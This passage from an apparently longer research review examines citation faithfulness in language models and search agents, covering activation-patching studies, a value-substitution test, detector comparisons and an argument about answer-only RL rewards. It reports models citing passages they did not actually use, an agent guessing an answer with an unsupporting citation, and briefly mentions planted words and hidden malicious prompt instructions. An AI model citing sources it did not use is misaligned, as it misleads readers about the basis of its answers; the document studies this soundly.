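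Matching words is often a good way to find the right source, which may be why models rely on it. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) tested how well language models and BM25, a formula that ranks passages by the words they share with a text, could pick the passage that supported an answer. The test used 1,375 questions about scientific papers. For the half of the questions where the answer and the correct passage shared the most words, BM25 and the best model, Gemma-4-26B, were each right 88.6% of the time. For the quarter with the least overlap, BM25 was right 29.9% of the time and Gemma 52.9%.

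Gemma must therefore be using something besides shared words, at least when few words are shared. A model that relied only on word matching would still look competent on most questions, but it would err mostly where a source words the fact differently or contradicts the claim in similar language. In SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the same paper found that supporting and contradicting evidence had almost the same word overlap with the claim (0.064 and 0.055, where 1 means identical vocabulary).

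Outside an experiment, a page may share words with an answer by chance, as the page about Berlin's nightlife does in Wallat and colleagues' example. Someone could also put the words there on purpose. Van Dort and Heuss warn that people who know what triggers a citation could use that knowledge to promote their own claims.

### How activation patching works

In the planting test, researchers change the prompt and observe the citation, so they have to guess what happens in between. Van Dort and Heuss examined the computation inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Its attention heads carry information from one token to another, and its feed-forward networks, or MLPs, process each token separately.

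Van Dort and Heuss used activation patching, which means copying activations from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". A researcher saves the model's activations from the Louvre prompt, then runs the Colosseum prompt but overwrites the activations in one part of the model with the saved ones. If the model now rates "Paris" as more likely than "Rome", that part carries information about which landmark the prompt names.

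Researchers can copy activations in either direction between a "clean" run, which produces the behaviour of interest, and a "corrupted" run, which doesn't. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run shows which parts are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction shows which parts are necessary for it.

The results can differ greatly. If a behaviour requires both part A and part B, breaking either one stops it. But if both are broken, repairing only A doesn't restore it.

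### Entity matching in Llama-3.1-8B

Van Dort and Heuss adapted PopQA, a set of questions that each ask for one fact. They ran every question twice, each time with one document in the prompt. For the question about the capital of Uganda, the document in the clean run was "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." In the corrupted run, it was a sentence with the same structure about something else. In the prompt, they told the model to cite the document if it was relevant, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation. They also supplied the start of the answer, "The capital of Uganda is".

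After naming the city, the model either opens a citation with a square bracket or ends the sentence with a full stop. The measure is the difference between the logits of these two tokens, which are the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends logit differences because they also reveal parts of a model that work against a behaviour. With LD for the logit difference, the score for a patch is:

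$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the difference is 3 in the clean run, where the citation bracket is more likely, and −5 in the corrupted run, where the full stop is more likely. If copying one part's clean activations into the corrupted run raises the difference to −1, the score is 4/8, so that part restores half of the drop between the two runs.

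Van Dort and Heuss found no single part that decides whether to cite. Many attention heads and MLPs contribute, in roughly three stages:

1. In the earliest layer, an MLP adds information to the word "Uganda" in the document. Attention then carries this information to "Uganda" in the question.
2. In layers 10 to 20, many heads and MLPs pass the signal on and strengthen it. Corrupting one head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the preference for citing, but restoring a single head typically recovered only 10% to 30%.
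3. In later layers, a few parts collect the signals at the end of the answer and raise the score of the bracket over the full stop.

The most striking result comes from the early stage, where copying the activations for "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other could restore the citation or break it, even though the question contains the same words in both runs. The model seems to mark the word as having already appeared in the document, and to use this mark to determine whether to cite.

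Van Dort and Heuss also looked at the answer token, "Kampala". If the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from it, they expected the activations at this token to be among the most important. The activations were not, so they concluded that citing and answering can run in parallel, with neither depending on the other. If they are right, a model can cite the document because it matches "Uganda" with "Uganda", while recalling "Kampala" from memory.

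This conclusion goes further than the evidence. Van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produced its answers, so they could not check whether the two processes overlap. Llama may also have known many of the answers. If it recalled "Kampala" from memory in both runs, the activations at that token would have been similar, and swapping them would have had little effect. The result would then not show what happens when the model needs the document.

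The choice of documents also limits what the experiment can show about entity matching. The irrelevant document had the same kind of subject and the same relation as the relevant one, so it might have named the capital of another country. The easiest way to tell them apart is to check which one mentions Uganda. Any model that followed the instructions would need something like entity matching for this, even if it also read the rest of the sentence carefully. As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, patching finds only the parts of a model that respond to the difference between the two prompts. A document that mentions Uganda but not its capital would be a more revealing comparison. If the model cited that document for "Kampala", it would be using entity matching as a shortcut and not just as a sensible first check.

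Van Dort and Heuss then tested whether they could control citations by strengthening or weakening the parts they had found. Multiplying the parts' outputs by 1.2 restored more than 90% of the citations that the model had wrongly left out, and multiplying them by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 citations to irrelevant documents. This is good evidence that these parts influence whether the model cites.

It is weaker evidence that they help the model choose the right source. Across the full set of PopQA questions, strengthening them produced more correct citations but also slightly more citations to irrelevant documents, and weakening them reduced both. Van Dort and Heuss also tried them on 6,808 questions from HotpotQA, which supplies several documents and requires the model to combine facts from more than one. The share of answers that cited exactly the right documents rose from 0.1% to 2.4%, a large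 relative gain, but nearly all the answers still had the wrong set of citations.

All of these results come from one small model. To locate the parts, van Dort and Heuss used only questions that followed a single sentence template, with one document in the prompt. The model had to decide whether to cite that document, while the planting test required choosing which of five passages to cite. Their results fit Khan and Bhuyan's, since a model that detects repeated names could easily cite a passage with "Heath Ledger" at the end. But nobody has shown that the same parts are responsible, or that they exist in Qwen or Command R+.

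Other work on model internals suggests that matching words is only part of how models choose citations. *FACTUM* (2026) studied citations in long reports and found that correct citations were associated with strong activity in the feed-forward networks, which apply a model's stored knowledge. Using memory therefore does not by itself indicate a bad citation, perhaps because a model needs to know something about a subject to recognise a passage that supports a claim about it.

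*On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) found that models use different internal parts to answer from memory than to copy an answer from a supplied text. A small set of attention heads involved in copying also tracks where in the text the answer came from, without being trained to do so. The paper uses these heads to identify sources without relying on the citations a model writes. So a model that takes its answer from a passage may contain the information needed for a faithful citation, even if the citation it writes is based on matching words.

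## Answers from memory with a retrieved source attached

The planting test doesn't show whether a model's answers come from the retrieved text or from its parametric memory. To find out, Abbas and colleagues changed a fact in the retrieved passages and asked the model the same question again.

### The value-substitution test

The test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and adds citations.
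2. The researchers pick a date or other number that appears in both the answer and the passages.
3. They replace it with a false value everywhere in the passages, including the titles.
4. The model answers the question again.

The researchers count an answer as coming from the passages if it contains the false value, and from memory if it contains the original value. They discard answers that contain neither. They also skip any value that appears in the question, because the model could get it from there.

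One question was when Apple made the first iPhone. After the researchers changed the year in the passages to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B answered that Apple released it on June 29, 1967, and cited two passages. The answer is clearly wrong, but the model took it from the retrieved text, as a faithful citation requires.

Another question was who plays Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit*. The researchers changed the film's year in the passages from 1977 to 1952. The model still dated the film to 1977, named Jerry Reed as the actor and cited three passages. None of those passages contained 1977 after the change, so the year came from memory.

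The second example also shows that the test's result applies to only one value in an answer. The test checked the year, although the question was about the actor. If the passages named Reed, the same three citations could be sound for the actor but not for the date.

### How often the models answered from memory

Abbas and colleagues ran the test on 800 questions from ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions. They used five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the share of classifiable answers that came from memory, and how often the model cited a source for each kind of value.

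| Model | From memory | 95% confidence interval | Cited, if from memory | Cited, if from the passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 0.6% to 2.6% | 17% (1 of 6) | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 4.5% to 9.3% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 6.1% to 11.2% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 6.0% to 11.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 10.4% to 16.9% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 12.6% to 19.4% | 94% | 98% |

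The four larger models cited sources for 89% to 100% of the values they recalled from memory, about as often as for values they took from the passages, so a citation was almost no help in telling the two apart. When these models took a value from the passages, the cited passage contained it in 86% to 99.5% of cases. The two smallest models often left out citations for both kinds of value.

Within the Qwen family, the share of answers from memory rises with model size, probably because larger models have memorized more. The evidence for the rise comes mostly from the two smallest models, since the intervals for the other three overlap. Factors other than size also matter, because Llama's rate was almost twice that of the Qwen model closest in size.

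On two other question sets, Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory in 4.5% and 2.4% of cases, or only four and three answers. Most answers in those sets contained no number that the researchers could change, so the test provides little evidence about explanations or lists of names.

### The passage titles

The first version of the test gave much higher rates because the researchers had changed the text of the passages but not their titles. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might have 2029 in its text. A model that answered "2016" could have read the year in the title, yet the test counted the answer as coming from memory.

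The researchers found the mistake when they compared the automatic labels with blind human judgments, which differed on 18 of 97 answers. The mistake caused 15 of those disagreements. Depending on the model and question set, the true value was still visible in a title or the question for 31% to 95% of the answers that the test had attributed to memory.

| Model | Questions | Rate with titles changed | Rate with titles unchanged | Inflated by a factor of |
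|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | QAMPARI | 2.4% | 16.2% | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ELI5 | 4.5% | 14.7% | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ASQA | 8.2% | 18.7% | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ASQA | 6.5% | 12.4% | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ASQA | 15.7% | 22.3% | 1.4 |

The mistake roughly doubled the rates for Qwen on ASQA and inflated the QAMPARI rate almost sevenfold. It also made the results look more consistent than they were. All five original rates were between 12% and 22%, and Abbas and colleagues at first took this as a sign that the effect was stable across question sets.

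Other clues may remain. For example, if a passage gives the correct date of a film's sequel, a program that replaces one number would leave that date in place. The corrected rates could therefore still be somewhat too high.

### Implausible values

The rates also depend on how far the researchers changed the value. They normally changed a year by 18 to 40 years, but tried smaller and larger changes with two of the models.

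| Change to the year | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model is more likely to accept a date that is slightly wrong than one that is off by a century, so the test partly measures how well the model recognises a bad source. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that the test measures resistance to contradicting evidence, which shows where an answer came from only if the false value is plausible. The smallest changes therefore give the best estimates, 4.6% and 8.5%.

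The rate also depends on the prompt. With Qwen2.5-7B, it was 5.4% with no worked examples in the prompt and 12.6% with four. The number of retrieved passages, from one to ten, made no clear difference.

About a quarter of Qwen2.5-14B's answers (140) included an objection to the altered source, which the test had not allowed for. For example, one question asks when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, and the altered passages gave the year as 2029. The model answered "December 20, 2029", cited two passages, and added that the dates seemed unusually high and might be an error. Such objections appeared in five of Llama's answers, one of Qwen2.5-7B's, and none of the smaller models'.

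About four-fifths of these answers involved an ordinary year, so the model wasn't reacting only to future dates. Even when the change was two to five years, 43 answers contained objections.

Abbas and colleagues count an answer as coming from the passage if it contains the passage's false value, even when the model objects to the passage. Leaving out the answers with objections would have raised the 14B model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. Human judges tended to attribute such answers to memory instead. Three annotators labelled 120 of the 14B model's answers, and their majority label differed from the automatic one on 20. In 15 of those 20, the model had followed the passage while objecting to it, and the annotators attributed the answer to memory.

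Neither label fits well, because the model used both its memory and the retrieved source. Such an answer is better for a reader than either alternative, because it accurately reports the cited source and warns that the source may be wrong.

### Why the entailment checks failed

Abbas and colleagues then looked for ways to identify answers that came from memory without running the whole test. They began with entailment checks, the usual way to score citation support. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen value from memory as more suspicious than one from the passages. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

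The main checker averaged 0.51 across the six models. It scored 0.53 for Qwen2.5-7B when it was given only the cited passages. Three other checkers did no better.

Abbas and colleagues attribute this failure to how models cite, not to a weak checker. In their view, a model that answers from memory picks a source that agrees with its answer, so the source passes any test of support.

Their own experiment contradicts this explanation. They had removed the true value from every passage, so a model that gave it from memory had no supporting passage to cite. None of the 35 values that Qwen2.5-7B gave from memory appeared in a passage it cited, whereas 96.5% of the cited values it took from the passages did. Searching the cited passages for each number would therefore have flagged all 35 values from memory and only 3.5% of the others.

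The checker therefore failed at an easy task, giving the values from memory a higher average support score (0.329) than the values from the passages (0.214). This is probably because it compared the general content of the two texts and did not account for the number. For example, a sentence about Jerry Reed in *Smokey and the Bandit* matches a passage about the film in almost every respect except the year.

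Other research has also found that checkers miss fine details. *AttributionBench* (2024) attributes more than 66% of checkers' errors to a failure to compare such details. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023) found that 30.6% of GPT-4's errors came from failing to compare details such as numbers and dates. Newer models can miss details too. In the legal test in *Is this Citation on Point?*, most of the wrong-page citations included a quotation. In 92% of the cases where GPT-5 accepted one of these quotations, the quoted words were not on the cited page.

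Abbas and colleagues used four fairly small checkers, and a stronger one would probably have caught many of the contradictions. Their results are a reason to distrust those checkers with dates, but they aren't evidence that support checks can't work in this situation.

The broader conclusion is still correct for ordinary passages. If the passages contain the true date and the model remembers it, a perfect checker would find support whether the model read the date or recalled it. The model doesn't need to search for an agreeing source, because any passage with the date supports the answer. To test whether models pick agreeing sources, researchers would need passages that disagree with one another, so that the model has a choice.

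### Comparing ten attribution methods

Abbas and colleagues compared ten methods on the same answers. None was designed to detect whether a value came from memory, but each measures something that might be related to it.

| What the method measures | Number of methods | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| How much the passages change the model's prediction at the value itself | 2 | 0.79 |
| How much they change its prediction of the whole sentence | 2 | 0.67 to 0.70 |
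| How much individual passages contribute | 4 | 0.59 to 0.67 |
| Whether a passage entails the statement | 1 | 0.51 |
| Whether the model's probabilities favour memory or the passages | 1 | 0.46 |

Methods in the top row do better than those in the second because most words in a sentence carry no information about where its date came from, so averaging over a dozen tokens dilutes the signal from the one that does. But the researchers knew which value they had changed, information a real detector would not have. When the detector had to examine every number in an answer, the score for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

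The third row includes removal-based methods, which delete part of the prompt and measure how much less likely the model's answer becomes. The simplest, called leave-one-out, deletes one passage at a time. *ContextCite* works with individual sentences. It removes random sets of them, records how likely the original answer is each time, and fits a linear formula to the results:

$$\ln \frac{p(v)}{1 - p(v)} \approx b + w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + \dots + w_d v_d$$

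Here *v*ᵢ is 1 if sentence *i* is in the prompt and 0 if it isn't, and *p*(*v*) is the probability of the original answer given the remaining sentences. The weight *w*ᵢ is the sentence's attribution score. The fitting procedure sets most weights to zero, because usually only a few sentences affect the answer. In one example, 32 random deletions were enough to score 98 sentences. An answer from memory should ideally receive no source.

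When researchers hid malicious instructions in a prompt and the model followed them, ContextCite ranked the hidden text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. But when Abbas and colleagues ran it on Qwen2.5-7B, separately from the ten methods, its AUROC for finding values from memory was 0.507, where 0.5 is chance.

One reason is that a model may be able to produce a value from memory and still follow the passages when they give a different one, as in the earlier Berlin example. Deleting the passages then hardly affects the answer, so a removal-based method attributes it to memory. The substitution test attributes the same answer to the passages, because it measures whether the model follows them rather than whether it needs them.

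*ProvenAI* (2026) widens the removal test by counting a document as influential if removing it changes either the answer or the citations. A document that affected only the citations can therefore count as influential, even though the answer didn't come from it.

### What the model knew and what it used

The best method in the comparison has a similar problem, because it mainly detects whether the model was confident of a value before it was given the passages. Abbas and colleagues checked this by running Qwen2.5-7B on the same questions without any passages.

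| Could the model give the value without passages? | Values tested | From memory | From the passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 220 | 29 (13.2%) | 191 |
| No | 205 | 6 (2.9%) | 199 |

Flagging every value the model knew would catch 29 of the 35 values it gave from memory, but would also raise 191 false alarms. The model is more likely to answer from memory when it knows a value, but it still usually follows the passages. Among the values it knew, the detector's AUROC was only 0.65.

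This makes the detector hard to use. Suppose that missing a value from memory is *c* times as harmful as a false alarm. Flagging then helps only if the share of flags that are correct is above this level:

$$\frac{1}{1 + c}$$

If a false flag is as harmful as a miss, flagging helps only when more than half of the flags are correct. The highest share on any model was 45%. If a miss is five times as harmful as a false flag, the threshold drops to 17%, and flagging can help. The largest benefit was with Qwen2.5-14B, where flagging reduced the total harm from errors by 46% but required flagging 35% of the values.

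Abbas and colleagues also found that the model's probabilities gave almost no information about where an answer came from once the passages were in the prompt. They concluded that a detector that reads the model's state while it answers is "reading the wrong quantity". But they examined only output probabilities, and information about the source may exist elsewhere in the model.

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, found that the activations of three small models contain information about whether an answer came from memory or from a supplied passage. They built pairs of tasks in which only one of these sources was available. They removed names the model knew from the passage, so it had to recall them, and left in names it didn't know, so it had to read them. A simple classifier trained on the activations distinguished the two cases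 with a score of up to 0.96, where 1 is perfect. Classifiers given only the text scored at most 0.68.

In ordinary RAG, both sources are often available, so it is less clear what the classifier measures. It may have learned to detect whether the passage contains the answer rather than whether the model used the passage. When Brink and colleagues gave models an unrelated passage that contained the right words, the classifier's accuracy fell to 72%.

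When the models knew an answer and the passage also gave it, the classifier attributed 87.1% of the answers to the passage, close to the 87% of known values for which Qwen2.5-7B followed the altered text. However, Brink and colleagues could not independently confirm the classifier's result in these cases. They also criticise tests that rely on conflicting information, because a model's choice between two conflicting sources may not show which one it uses when they agree. That criticism also applies to the substitution test.

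### Asking the model for its source

Another approach is to ask the model where its answer came from. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, studied how four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters answer this question. When a model names Paris as France's capital after reading a document, it reports the document as its source if the document says so, and its own knowledge if the document is about Canada.

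A model could produce this report by reading the document again and comparing it with the answer. To test this, the researchers removed or replaced the document after the model answered but before asking about the source, and the report never changed. In the main experiment, they took two runs with the same question and answer but different documents, and copied the stored activations for the question and answer from one run into the other. The report then always matched the run that supplied the activations.

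The reports therefore depend on information the model stored while answering, which is a better basis for a source report than a guess made afterwards. Changing the same kind of activations while the model was answering also made it switch between the document and its memory in 51% to 85% of runs, which suggests that the information has some connection to how the model chooses its source.

But Afendulev and colleagues could not tell whether the stored information records that the model used the document or only that the document contained the answer. In the example about Paris, the model reports the document as its source even though it could have answered without it. They also selected only runs in which the model had reported the source they expected, so the experiment can't show how often such reports are accurate.

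### Evidence from larger models

Abbas and colleagues tested no models above 14 billion parameters. Their detectors need token probabilities that the makers of closed models don't provide, but the substitution test needs only the model's answers, so researchers could run it on any model. No one seems to have published a version that tests the largest models and also examines their citations.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports the closest test. It put a single sentence containing a false answer before each of 450 factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. These models are no longer current, but they are far more capable than Qwen2.5-14B, and they almost never answered from memory when the sentence contradicted it.

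Part of the reason is that the models often had no correct answer to remember. Without the false sentence, GPT-5.5 answered 62% of the questions correctly and Claude 52%. But in a version where the prompt reminded the models of their earlier answers, GPT-5.5 still accepted the false sentence for 98.2% of the questions it had answered correctly, and Claude for 93.2%.

The models followed the false sentence less often when they had given their own answer earlier in the conversation. GPT-5.5 followed it 84.0% of the time and Claude 85.1%. For the best-known facts, the rates were about 71% and 72%. This may matter for search agents, which can write down a likely answer in their reasoning before searching for it.

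Instructions had the largest effect. When the prompt warned that the document might contain errors and told the models to use their own knowledge, the three closed models followed the document only 6% to 12% of the time. Jeripity Venkata did not ask for citations in any of these tests.

*ClashEval* (2024) found less reassuring results when a model's own answer was right and the supplied text was wrong. Claude Opus kept its own answer 58.5% of the time and GPT-4o 32.7%. The gap between these results and the newer ones may reflect differences in the false texts as well as the age of the models.

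*DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) tested search agents instead of models with a fixed prompt. It replaced the search engine with a program that wrote a new document for each query, and in one condition every document contained severe factual errors. On HotpotQA, which draws on Wikipedia, gpt-5-mini still answered 60% of questions correctly at its medium reasoning setting, and all twelve systems answered at least 10% correctly. On BrowseComp-Plus, which asks about obscure facts that models are unlikely to remember, accuracy fell almost to zero.

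These agents therefore followed false text much less often than the models in Jeripity Venkata's test. The errors were severe, and the documents did not have to agree with one another, so an agent that searched several times had more evidence that they were wrong. This fits the finding by Abbas and colleagues that models answer from memory more often when the false value is less plausible.

Rousseau and colleagues did not score citations either, but they found that an agent can do well on HotpotQA even if its search results are useless. They therefore recommend that anyone who uses HotpotQA to evaluate a search agent also test the model without search.

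## The argument that answer-only rewards loosen citations from reasoning

Most of the models in these experiments cited unfaithfully before anyone had trained them as search agents. Developers who go on to train such models only for correct answers may make the problem worse. The argument that they will has four premises:

1. The reward depends only on the final answer.
2. A model can reach a correct answer without using the source it cites.
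3. Training makes the cheapest route to the reward more common.
4. Nothing else in training restores the link between the citation and the reasoning.

The conclusion is that citations become less faithful as training goes on. However, the premise about the easiest route is wrong as stated. Without it, the argument shows only that answer-only training does nothing to keep citations faithful, not that it makes them less faithful.

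### What the reward depends on

Suppose a model makes eight rollouts for one question and four reach the correct answer. Two of those four cite a page that supports the answer, and the other two cite an unrelated page. The mean and standard deviation of the reward are both 0.5, so GRPO gives each correct rollout an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and each wrong one −1.

| Rollouts | Answer | Cited page | Reward | Advantage |
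|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Correct | Supports the answer | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | Correct | Unrelated | 1 | +1 |
| 4 | Wrong | Any | 0 | −1 |

Every correct rollout gets +1, whatever it cites. In the words of Khan and Bhuyan, "Citing the wrong passage is free."

The reward often depends on slightly more than the answer. Zhang and colleagues give a reward of 0 to any rollout that breaks the required format or exceeds a limit on tokens or tool calls. The judge that scores their agents' answers also receives the whole response, including citations, but is instructed to extract the final answer and compare only that with the reference. R-Search, one of the agents Khan and Bhuyan tested, was also rewarded for steps in its search. None of these rules checks a citation against the page it points to, so the premise still holds for citations.

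### Correct answers without the cited page

A model can answer from memory without using the page it cites. When Abbas and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B without any passages, it could still produce about half of the values they tested.

An agent can also earn an answer-only reward by guessing. Zhang and colleagues asked their agents for the nationality of a journalist whom a spy had helped with research for a novel. After 37 rounds, an agent trained only for correct answers had not identified the spy. It settled on David Ignatius, an American columnist who writes spy novels, answered "American", and cited a Wikipedia page that describes Ignatius as American. The page supports the sentence it is attached to, but it gives no reason to think that Ignatius is the journalist in the question. The correct answer was Australian. If the journalist had been American, the same guess with the same citation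 would have earned full reward in training.

How often this happens depends on the questions. When the answer is a name at the end of a long chain of clues, few guesses succeed, and small models like Qwen2.5-7B can rarely answer from memory. An agent usually has to find the right pages to answer these questions, although it can still cite other pages.

### Why the average push on a citation is zero

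An outcome reward doesn't measure effort, so a correct answer gets the same reward no matter how much work the model did to reach it. Training makes a piece of text more likely if the rollouts that contain it get higher rewards, on average, than those that don't. A citation that the model writes after its answer can't affect the rollout's reward, because the model has already given the answer.

This can be proved. In GRPO and similar methods, each token contributes to the update in proportion to the rollout's advantage multiplied by the gradient of the token's log-probability. That gradient, written ∇ log π, is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make the token more likely. Let *h* be everything in the rollout up to and including the answer, *c* the citation that follows, and π(*c* | *h*) the probability that the model writes that citation. The advantage, *A*, depends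 on which answers in the group are correct, so it is the same for every possible *c*. The citation's average contribution is:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[A\,\nabla \log \pi(c \mid h)\right] = \mathbb{E}_h\left[A \sum_{c} \pi(c \mid h)\,\nabla \log \pi(c \mid h)\right]$$

The gradient of log π is the gradient of π divided by π, so the π in front of it cancels:

$$\sum_{c} \pi(c \mid h)\,\nabla \log \pi(c \mid h) = \sum_{c} \nabla \pi(c \mid h) = \nabla \sum_{c} \pi(c \mid h) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

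The probabilities of all possible citations add up to 1 however the parameters change, so the gradient of their sum is zero. *Extra Material*, part of OpenAI's teaching material on reinforcement learning, proves more generally that, on average, a reward contributes nothing to the gradient for actions taken after it. In answer-only training, the program calculates the reward at the end of the rollout, but the proof requires only that nothing written after the answer can change the reward.

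Suppose a model has correctly answered "Berlin", and then cites an encyclopedia page with probability 0.7 and a page about nightlife with probability 0.3. The advantage is +1. If the model cites the encyclopedia, the update raises that page's lead over the other (the gap between their raw scores) in proportion to 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If it cites the nightlife page, the update lowers the lead in proportion to 0.7. On average, the change is:

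$$0.7 \times 0.3 - 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0$$

The good citation gets frequent small pushes and the bad one gets occasional large pushes, and the two cancel out.

### Drift

Individual updates can still change how a model cites, even when the average change is zero. If a model cites a supporting page half the time, four correct rollouts will split evenly, as in the table, only 37.5% of the time. In the remaining cases, the update favours whichever kind of citation was more common, which is equally likely to be supporting or non-supporting.

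Over many updates, these nudges add up to a random walk. Zhang and colleagues trained on 2,234 questions three times, 16 at a time, or about 420 updates. If every nudge were the same size, a random walk of 420 steps would typically end about 20 steps from where it started, while a steady push in one direction would cover all 420. Drift can therefore change how a model cites, but slowly compared with changes that the reward consistently reinforces.

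Khan and Bhuyan reason that, because the reward does not depend on citations, a model keeps citing as it did after its original training. Experiments with random rewards suggest that behaviour can change even when the reward carries no information about it. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with rewards assigned by coin flip. They tracked the model's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability over different outputs. Entropy fell steadily when they used the usual cap on the size of each update and rose when they removed the cap.

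If citations behave in the same way, training with the cap would strengthen a model's existing tendencies. A model that usually picks passages by matching words might come to do so almost every time. This is a guess, because the experiment involved no citations. It also used coin-flip rewards, which reward and penalise outputs equally often, whereas a citation after a correct answer always gets a positive advantage.

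### Sources that come before the answer

The proof doesn't apply to anything that affects the answer. OpenAI gives the example of someone who each morning either jogs or goes to work early, with even odds. Once you know they went to work early, the odds that they jogged are no longer even. Similarly, if an agent's answer is correct, the agent is more likely than usual to have opened a page that states it.

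Suppose an agent is equally likely to open page A, after which it answers correctly 80% of the time, or page B, after which it does so 40% of the time. Using the rewards themselves in place of advantages, the same calculation as before gives:

$$0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 - 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.1$$

The average push is now positive, so training makes the agent more likely to open page A. An answer-only reward can therefore teach a model to find and read good sources.

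An answer-only reward can favour reading retrieved passages over answering from memory, even when reading takes more work. Qwen2.5-7B answered more TriviaQA questions correctly with retrieved passages than from memory, even without search training. On questions like these, the reward favours reading because it is more reliable. So the premise that the reward favours the route requiring the least work is wrong.

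The reward can reinforce citations too, if the model chooses them before it answers. Cohere's standard prompt, for example, has Command R+ list the passages it should cite before it writes its answer. If a developer trained a model this way, and listing the right passages led to better answers, the reward would make good lists more common. It would also reinforce the habit of looking for a citation and correcting the answer when the source contradicts it.

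Putting the citation before the answer isn't enough, however. Zhang and colleagues' agents write their cited explanation above the exact answer, but in the rollout about the Canadian road, the agent had settled on its answer before it looked for a citation, so it would presumably have given the same answer whichever page it cited. When the chance of a correct answer is the same for every possible citation, the average push on the citation is zero, wherever the citation appears.

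### How drift could become decline

The proof covers only what the citation tokens contribute to an update. The same parameters also produce the model's reasoning and answers, so an update that improves the answers can change the citations as a side effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, van Dort and Heuss found that many parts across many layers help determine whether the model cites, and those parts probably have other functions too. The theory doesn't predict whether the side effect will improve citations or make them worse. A model that learns to read passages more closely may also cite them better, while one that learns to stop as soon as it has a likely answer may cite worse.

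Limits on length and tool calls have a more predictable effect. Suppose one of the two well-cited rollouts in the table runs extra searches to find support and exceeds the limit. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, its reward falls to 0 even though its answer is correct. Only three of the eight rollouts now have a reward of 1, so the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. The advantage of the rollout that exceeded the limit drops from +1 to −0.77, while the advantages of the two rollouts that cite unrelated pages rise to +1.29. If agents that look for support exceed the limit more often than agents that don't, the limit consistently pushes training away from looking for support.

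The training formula can also favour short answers without an explicit length limit. In its original form, GRPO divides each rollout's contribution by the rollout's length. If two correct rollouts have the same advantage, but one has 400 tokens and the other has 500 because it includes a cited explanation, each token in the shorter one gets 25% more weight. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) shows that this division favours shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones. The paper found the same division in all five open-source versions of Proximal Policy Optimization that it examined, although the method's formula doesn't include it.

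The resulting pressure on citations may be small. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias has little effect in GRPO because the contributions of correct and incorrect rollouts roughly balance, and that it matters more in a later variant called GSPO, where answers tend to get steadily shorter. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) explains that another method, DAPO, divides by the total number of tokens in the group instead. Zhang and colleagues do the same, so this bias can't explain much of what happened to their agents' citations. Where the bias operates, it discourages a model from writing citations at all, but doesn't favor bad citations over good ones of the same length.

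Answering from memory could also cause a decline. If a model answers the training questions more reliably from memory than from reading, the reward will make answers from memory more common, and any citations on those answers will be unfaithful. This is most likely when the questions are about well-known facts or the search engine is poor. It is unlikely when developers have deliberately made the questions obscure, as Zhang and colleagues' training questions were.

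Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can bring out memorised answers, but researchers disagree about how to interpret it. Qwen's mathematics models improved on a standard test even when researchers trained them with random or incorrect rewards. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes such gains to shortcuts through memorised answers, and identifies model layers that it holds responsible for the switch from reasoning to recall. Chen and colleagues found similar gains in models from other families and concluded that memorised test questions can't fully explain them. None of these models had retrieved pages to read, so the results don't show whether a search agent would make the same switch.

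### Whether anything else restores the link

Developers often begin by training the model to imitate good examples. Zhang and colleagues used 832 rollouts from a stronger model, GLM-4.6. This stage can teach an agent to cite, but it ends before reward-based training begins, so it can't correct citations that later drift from the reasoning.

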